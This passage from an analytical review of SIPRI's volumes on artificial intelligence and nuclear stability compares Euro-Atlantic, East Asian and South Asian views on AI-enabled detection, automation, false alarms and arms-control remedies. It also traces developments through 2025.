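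The fear may also be well founded. Stefanick quotes an analyst who wrote in 2020 that the US Navy had made it known that it contemplated attacking Russian missile submarines in their bastions. He also cites advice that Washington consider limiting its operations against Chinese missile submarines to reduce the nuclear risk. Horowitz (2026), in *Testimony Prepared for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, describes a major expansion of China's undersea forces, which may create more opportunities for such incidents. Sonar that finds one missile submarine in four is useless for a disarming strike but could still start a nuclear crisis.

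### Uncrewed combat aircraft

Bronk describes another route to nuclear use, through air defence. The British air force had about 145 Typhoon fighters when he wrote, but only around 55 were generally available for the front line, partly because pilots need aircraft to train in. An uncrewed force would need far fewer training flights, so most of its aircraft would be available to fight. They could also fly further than crewed aircraft of similar size, and commanders could accept heavier losses. By 2005 the uncrewed American X-45 prototypes had shown they could work as a group to detect and attack air-defence missile sites.

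Russia, China, North Korea and Pakistan rely heavily on ground-based air defences to protect critical sites. If uncrewed aircraft could break through those defences, these states might fear a disarming strike and feel pressure to use their nuclear weapons before losing them. Bronk expects the aircraft to choose and attack targets on their own, within rules set in advance, because an enemy would jam their satellite links. He also asks whether shooting down an uncrewed aircraft would be less provocative than killing a pilot, and therefore more likely.

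The nearest thing to a test so far is Ukraine's use of AI-enabled drones to strike Russian strategic bomber bases and early-warning radar, which Chernavskikh and Palayer (2025) report in SIPRI's *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*. Russia did not use nuclear weapons in response, even though its revised 2024 nuclear doctrine explicitly includes drones among the aerospace attacks that might lead it to do so. Attacks on nuclear-related targets can therefore happen without nuclear retaliation, but Ukraine could not have destroyed Russia's deterrent. The United States might be able to threaten much more of it, so Russia could respond differently to American strikes.

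### Poseidon and the B-21

Horowitz predicts that the states least sure of their second-strike capability will be the most likely to automate, because they have the most to gain from speed and from weapons that work after an attack has killed the leadership or cut communications. He contrasts the United States, which he considers relatively secure, with Russia, which fears American conventional and nuclear strength.

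American policy on the B-21 Raider, a new bomber that can carry nuclear weapons, fits his prediction. The bomber's designers allowed for flight without a crew, but the Air Force has said that it sees no nuclear role for uncrewed aircraft. In 2016 the general in charge of the Air Force's bombers said of nuclear missions, "I like the man in the loop". The B-21 made its first flight in 2023 with a crew.

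Russia has pursued Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone. Horowitz writes that it could wait off an enemy's coast indefinitely and would be very hard to find. In June 2025, Chernavskikh and Palayer wrote that it had not yet been deployed. That October, President Vladimir Putin announced a test in which the drone ran on its nuclear power unit.

Two weapons are weak evidence for a general rule. Boulanin points out that Poseidon has to be autonomous because nobody can steer a vehicle remotely at such depths, so its autonomy may reflect this technical constraint more than Russian insecurity. Russia also has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals. The argument becomes circular if Russia's interest in Poseidon is the evidence that it feels insecure. A better test would measure insecurity separately and include states with small arsenals.

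Uncrewed weapons might also calm a crisis. Boulanin argues that leaders could send out an uncrewed vehicle and later recall it, whereas they generally cannot recall a ballistic missile. This argument makes sense for aircraft with a working radio link but is less convincing for Russia's Poseidon, since Topychkanov questions how Russia could stay in contact with the vehicle without revealing its position or risking a lost connection in combat.

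### Indirect effects through computers and people

A nuclear deterrent must always let authorized people detect an attack and respond, and never let anyone else launch. Avin and Amadae examine the many systems beyond weapons and command that a deterrent needs to meet both requirements, including communications satellites, planning simulators and the news sources that officials read. These systems often have weaker protection than the core command network, and armed forces are more likely to introduce machine learning into them.

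The opacity of machine learning could make supporting systems easier to compromise. AI could also make attacks cheaper and harder to trace, even attacks on systems that do not use AI. A foreign government could also target people, using tailored messages or faked videos to influence officials who set budgets, potential recruits, or public support for nuclear forces.

Avin and Amadae admit that it is hard to trace a path from a compromised supporting system to an unauthorized launch. They make a stronger argument about uncertainty. Deterrence works by displaying strength, while a cyberattack usually works only as long as the victim does not know about it. A state may therefore make threats it cannot carry out because an enemy has secretly disabled its forces, or strike early because it suspects sabotage. The attacker may not even realize that a system it regards as conventional also serves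 nuclear forces, so Avin and Amadae advise governments to treat shared systems as nuclear when they assess the risk of adding AI. They doubt that threatening nuclear retaliation for cyberattacks would help, since it adds another way for a false alarm to start a war.

### SIPRI's 2025 reassessment

Chernavskikh and Palayer support the volume's warning about conventional uses of AI, although they rely on scenarios and existing studies rather than new measurements. They see entanglement on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in computer networks. For instance, American early-warning satellites detect both nuclear and non-nuclear attacks, and Russia's Iskander system can fire missiles with either nuclear or conventional warheads.

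They are more specific than Rickli about second-strike forces. They expect large and varied arsenals to remain relatively secure in the near term, even against AI-enabled weapons, while smaller ones may become more vulnerable. The danger Rickli described is therefore greater for states with smaller arsenals, and Horowitz's prediction about automation most needs testing for those same states.

They also give much more attention to decision-support software, which the 2019 volume discusses only briefly. Such software can describe a situation, predict what will happen or recommend an action. Even software that only describes a situation can influence a leader through its wording or layout. Prediction works well for physical events, such as where a missile will land, but much less well for an enemy's intentions, on which deterrence depends.

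The effect of an error would depend on a country's nuclear posture. A state that can launch within minutes has less time to catch a mistake than one that stores its warheads apart from its missiles. Chernavskikh and Palayer recommend requiring human authorization at several points before any nuclear use, which would be a larger change for countries where one leader can order a launch alone.

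## How the East Asian and South Asian volumes compare

SIPRI designed its workshops in Stockholm, Beijing and Colombo partly to test whether AI would affect nuclear relations differently in each region. The essays in Volume I reached broadly the same conclusions, whatever the author's country. Boulanin thought the cold war had shaped how these authors understood the problem, and he expected experts from East and South Asia to "draw a different picture".

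Lora Saalman, then a SIPRI researcher, edited Volume II, *East Asian Perspectives* (October 2019). It has 13 authors: five from China, three from South Korea, two from Japan, two from Russia, and Saalman, who is American. Topychkanov edited Volume III, *South Asian Perspectives* (April 2020), whose eight contributors come from India, Pakistan, Sri Lanka, Russia and the Netherlands.

The three volumes differ, but they are a weaker test of the hypothesis than they appear. They share their main definitions, and their authors had read or heard one another's work. Li Xiang, an engineer at the China Shipbuilding Information Center, cites three chapters of Volume I. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University based one of her tables on workshop talks by Topychkanov and the Japanese diplomat Nishida Michiru. Saalman wrote the introduction, two chapters and the conclusion of Volume II, and translated three of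 the Chinese chapters. Some of the agreement may therefore be borrowed, and some of the differences may reflect whom SIPRI invited.

### Whose weapons are easier to find

Volume I's argument about second-strike capability mostly concerns submarines, while Li worries more about missiles on trucks. China has had far fewer nuclear weapons than the United States and has relied on hiding them, so that an attacker could never be sure of destroying them all. Li calls this "first-strike uncertainty". If the United States could use software to work out where the launchers deploy, which roads they use and where they fire from, the uncertainty would disappear. China would then have to raise the alert level of its forces, and both sides would lean towards striking first.

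Li's main evidence is a 2017 experiment in which University of Missouri researchers trained a deep learning model on about 2200 satellite images of surface-to-air missile sites. The model then found such sites in China in 42 minutes with about 90 per cent accuracy, compared with the nearly 60 hours a person would have needed. But these sites have a recognizable layout and tend to stay in place, and Li concedes that camouflaged ones caused difficulty. The 42 minutes also covers only a search through existing images, which is very different from tracking a moving launcher.

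AI can also help countries hide their missiles and submarines. Li suggests using it to plan missile routes around satellite passes, improve decoys and make submarines quieter. He adds that a navy with better software for identifying submarines would be less likely to sink a missile submarine by mistake. China needs this help at sea more than Britain or the United States does, because its submarines are relatively noisy and the South China Sea is shallow.

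Chinese authors disagree about how much AI will affect strategic stability. Jiang Tianjiao of Shanghai International Studies University accepts that better surveillance could weaken deterrence, but thinks people have probably exaggerated AI's strategic role. History, bureaucratic rivalry and bias influence leaders' decisions, and he doubts that AI can do much to change how they respond to a threat. Cai sees a much larger role for AI. She identifies five ways it could affect stability, from its effects on nuclear forces themselves to governments' anxiety about falling behind, and expects the effects to be mostly negative.

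The Korean peninsula is a case that Volume I barely discusses. Su Fei, a Chinese researcher at SIPRI, describes Dronebot Jeontudan, a South Korean drone unit whose main job is to watch North Korea's nuclear and missile sites. In a war it could also attack in swarms. A country without nuclear weapons might therefore weaken the deterrent of one that has them. Arie Koichi, a Japanese defence researcher, instead worries that AI could undermine the American promise to protect Japan and South Korea with nuclear weapons.

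In South Asia, Pakistan plans against India, which plans against both Pakistan and China. Topychkanov reports that Indian authors often object to the label "South Asia" in nuclear matters because it leaves China out. India's having two rivals makes restraint harder to arrange, since any reconnaissance software India bought to find Chinese launchers could probably be adapted to find Pakistani ones. The contributors to Volume III accept that AI could cast doubt on second-strike forces, but they do not endorse the view that it could cause a nuclear war in the region in the foreseeable future.

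### False alarms and missed attacks

In Volume II, Saalman writes that American analysts worry mostly about false positives, when a warning system reports an attack that is not happening. Chinese analysts worry more about false negatives, when the system misses a fast and stealthy strike. They have in mind American programmes such as Conventional Prompt Global Strike, which aims to hit distant targets quickly with non-nuclear weapons. People who fear false alarms want more checks before anyone acts, while those who fear a missed attack want earlier detection and a faster response, and may accept more automation to get them.

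Two sensible governments might respond differently to the same alarm, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the harm from launching on a false alarm is 100, and let *m* be the extra harm a government expects if it waits and the attack turns out to be real. If *p* is the probability that the alarm is real, launching looks better when *p* × *m* is greater than (1 − *p*) × 100, or equivalently when *p* is greater than 100 ÷ (100 + *m*).

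A government whose submarines would survive an attack loses little by waiting. If it sets *m* at 5, it must be more than 95 per cent sure that an alarm is real before it launches. A government that expects to lose its entire deterrent might set *m* at 100, and would launch if it were more than 50 per cent sure. In the earlier example of two independent sensors, about 91 per cent of alarms were real. The first government would wait, while the second would launch, and about one in eleven of its launches would start a nuclear war by mistake.

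Saalman bases her account of Chinese thinking on 904 Chinese-language articles, papers and books. China's 2015 military strategy included "rapid response". The 2019 version left it out, but she still found it in technical writing, which rarely discussed keeping a human in the loop. She concludes that fear of missing an attack could push China towards automation that produces false alarms.

The literature she reviewed is not ideal for this purpose, because much of it deals with fault detection, simulation and remote sensing, and engineers writing about those subjects have little reason to discuss who authorizes a nuclear launch. She cites only one conference paper, on data links for drones, as evidence that the human is missing. Li, in the same volume, writes that people must keep ultimate control over nuclear weapons.

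Saalman finds that Russia shares China's fear of failing to detect an attack. The same fear was behind the Soviet launch-on-warning posture. It appears wherever a government doubts that its forces would survive an attack, which suggests that a state's position in a rivalry matters more than its region.

### Who wants to automate, and who can

A weak state has more reason to automate but usually less money to do so. Vasily Kashin, a Russian specialist on China's defence industry, notes that Russia's economy in 2018 was 15.7 per cent the size of China's and 19.4 per cent that of America's, measured by purchasing power. Russia has therefore concentrated its spending on a few fields, including AI, with mixed results. Its missile forces began using the Nerekhta, a small robotic vehicle that guards nuclear assets against saboteurs. But operators of the Uran-9, a robotic light tank, could not see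 enough of their surroundings to work well with other troops.

Saalman sees an opportunity for China in cheap drones, which could work in swarms to track or obstruct much more expensive American ships and aircraft. Some of those ships and aircraft might carry nuclear weapons, so a collision could start a crisis that neither side wanted. China also does not say whether certain missiles are nuclear or conventional. This may discourage an attack, but it makes a conventional launch easier to mistake for a nuclear one.

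North Korea perhaps has the strongest motive to pursue military AI, because it is much weaker than its opponents. Yet Su Fei thinks sanctions and technical limits make a North Korean nuclear-armed drone unlikely soon, and she pays more attention to cyberattacks. India and Pakistan are also behind. According to Volume III, India's progress in military AI was modest and Pakistan's even less visible, apparently in part because defence research was underfunded and inefficient.

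Horowitz predicts that insecure states will automate first, which would put Pakistan and North Korea near the front. These cases qualify his prediction, because a state that needs the technology may still be unable to develop it. The comparison is uncertain, since states may have programmes that outsiders cannot see.

Cai is more hopeful that developing countries can catch up. She writes that Britain was decades or even centuries ahead of China in technology when it launched the First Opium War in 1839, whereas developing countries can now follow advances such as smartphones and cashless payment within a year or two. That may hold for consumer products, but early warning also needs satellites, radars and secret data, which are harder to acquire.

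The worry in South Asia dates back to at least 1988, when an Indian minister, quoted by Topychkanov, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that command systems were in danger of "becoming increasingly automated". That was ten years before the tests that established India and Pakistan as nuclear-armed states.

### Remedies

Sauer recommends no-first-use policies and lower alert levels, which would give leaders more time to examine a warning. China already has a no-first-use policy and India has a qualified one, while Pakistan has refused to adopt one. The Asian volumes show how much such restraint depends on a state trusting its weapons to survive an attack, and AI may weaken that trust. At the Beijing workshop, a Chinese expert said that American advances might turn China's second strike into a "third strike", after successive attacks had left it little chance to retaliate. China would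 then need to take countermeasures in advance. Li likewise expects China to raise its alert level if it becomes vulnerable.

Li partly shares Rickli's wish for openness about AI. He proposes that China and the United States exchange information about AI-enabled strategic weapons and accept that each is vulnerable to the other. But he also recommends using AI for concealment and deception. The two proposals are compatible only if governments disclose what their systems are for and what limits they observe, while keeping their missile locations secret.

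Kaspersen and King propose politically binding agreements not to interfere with command-and-control structures. They doubt that treaties can keep up with the technology, and because industry develops much of it, they want companies and researchers in the discussion. They also see uses for AI in arms control, such as software from the University of California, Berkeley, that helps detect nuclear tests in seismic data. Avin and Amadae go further and suggest that rivals share methods of protecting their nuclear computers. The United States has an interest in securing Russia's command system because it could suffer more than anyone from a malfunction there.

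Li also favours pledges of restraint in cyberspace and cites China's 2015 agreements with Russia and the United States as precedents. The agreement with the United States is a weak precedent because its central commitment concerned the theft of trade secrets. Su Fei identifies a harder problem. American experts have discussed using "left of launch" cyberattacks to disable North Korean missiles before they take off, and a promise not to interfere with command systems could require Washington to give up that option.

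The East Asian volume is more useful on the design of arms control. Nishida argues that an agreement needs a clearly defined object and a way to verify compliance. AI is a poor fit because the same software has civilian and military uses, so he prefers rules about behaviour. He thinks defensive applications such as early warning are a more promising place to begin.

Vadim Kozyulin of the PIR Center in Moscow would instead update existing agreements. He suggests adding uncrewed combat aircraft to the Vienna Document, under which European and Central Asian states exchange military data, and adding new weapon categories to the limits in the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe. East Asia could copy both measures. An advantage of his approach is that inspectors can count aircraft, whereas they cannot tell how autonomous an aircraft is by looking at it.

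Hwang Il-Soon and Kim Ji-Sun, two South Korean nuclear engineers, avoid much of this difficulty by proposing a ban on nuclear-powered autonomous nuclear weapons such as Poseidon. These are much easier to define than "military AI" because they have a reactor, a warhead and no crew. Hwang and Kim want to ban them because an explosion would scatter material from the reactor as well as the warhead and could contaminate the environment for tens of thousands of years. However, Russia would have to give up a weapon it has spent years developing.

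Contributors to Volume III disagree about the form an agreement should take. Some want a legally binding international treaty to limit military AI, and one chapter argues for a pre-emptive ban on lethal autonomous weapons. Others think regional confidence-building is more feasible, starting with talks on nuclear doctrines and capabilities that would also cover AI. They are encouraged by unofficial security dialogues between Chinese, Indian and Pakistani experts.

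### The closing report

The three editors, with Su Fei and Moa Peldán Carlsson, wrote SIPRI's closing report of June 2020. They kept Rickli's argument that a government may react to a rival's investment in AI long before the technology works. They also expected nuclear forces to adopt AI slowly. They found it hard to imagine AI alone causing the use of nuclear weapons, since political tension and poor communication would matter at least as much.

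The report refines the regional hypothesis by considering which side gains from AI. AI could reduce stability if it helps a dominant power weaken a rival's deterrent, but if it helps the weaker power, it may restore the balance and make both sides more secure. The report therefore examines eight nuclear-armed states individually. This is better than grouping them by region, because China's problem with the United States is more like Russia's than like India's problem with Pakistan.

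It still leaves out how the weaker side uses the technology. The decoys and better-planned missile routes Li describes would let China wait before responding. Software that launched missiles faster would also strengthen China's deterrent, but it would leave less time to discover a false alarm.

The closing report recommends educating officials, industry and civil society about the risks, building confidence through transparency, cooperating on solutions and on uses of AI for arms control, and agreeing on concrete limits on AI in nuclear forces. Its main recommendations do not cover no-first-use or alert levels. Leaving these out is politically realistic, but Sauer's proposals would have reduced the danger from all false alarms, including those unrelated to AI.

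### Developments since 2020

China has responded to its vulnerability mainly by building more weapons. SIPRI's estimate of its arsenal rose from 290 warheads in 2019 to at least 600 in 2025, and China has built hundreds of new missile silos. Li's description of a small force that relies on mobile missiles is therefore out of date. The US Defense Department also reports that China is developing an "early warning counterstrike" capability, a form of launch on warning. Saalman predicted a move in this direction, but satellites, radars and silos are enough to explain it, and it does not show that China uses machine learning in its launch decisions.

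China is also acquiring the kinds of systems that its analysts feared from the United States. Saalman reported in 2019 that China was developing extra-large underwater drones, and it displayed such vehicles at a parade in Beijing in September 2025. Its planned network of undersea sensors could help protect its own submarines and expose American ones. Volume II presents China chiefly as a country whose forces others are trying to find, but by 2026 China was also developing the means to find theirs.

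Most of the diplomatic remedies have had little success. The United States considered a no-first-use policy in 2022 and rejected it. Kaspersen and King hoped governments would address technological risk at the review conference, which took place two years late, in August 2022, and ended without an agreed document. Russia left the treaty on conventional forces in 2023, and China suspended arms control talks with the United States in July 2024. A rare exception was the statement on human control by Biden and Xi in November 2024.

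South Asia had a more direct test in May 2025, when India and Pakistan fought for four days with missiles and large numbers of drones. Neither used nuclear weapons, which is consistent with the cautious forecast in Volume III. But Indian missiles hit an air base near Rawalpindi, not far from the headquarters of the organization that manages Pakistan's nuclear arsenal. In a longer war, Pakistan might have found it hard to tell such a strike from an attack on its nuclear command. Chernavskikh and Palayer also expect AI to threaten smaller arsenals first, which is another reason not to be too reassured by the outcome of such a short conflict.

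India's accidental launch of a cruise missile into Pakistan in March 2022 supports the case for regional confidence-building. The missile carried no warhead and killed nobody, and Pakistan did not retaliate, but India took two days to acknowledge the launch publicly. A rule requiring each side to report an accidental launch immediately would have helped, and the two governments could agree on one without first defining AI.
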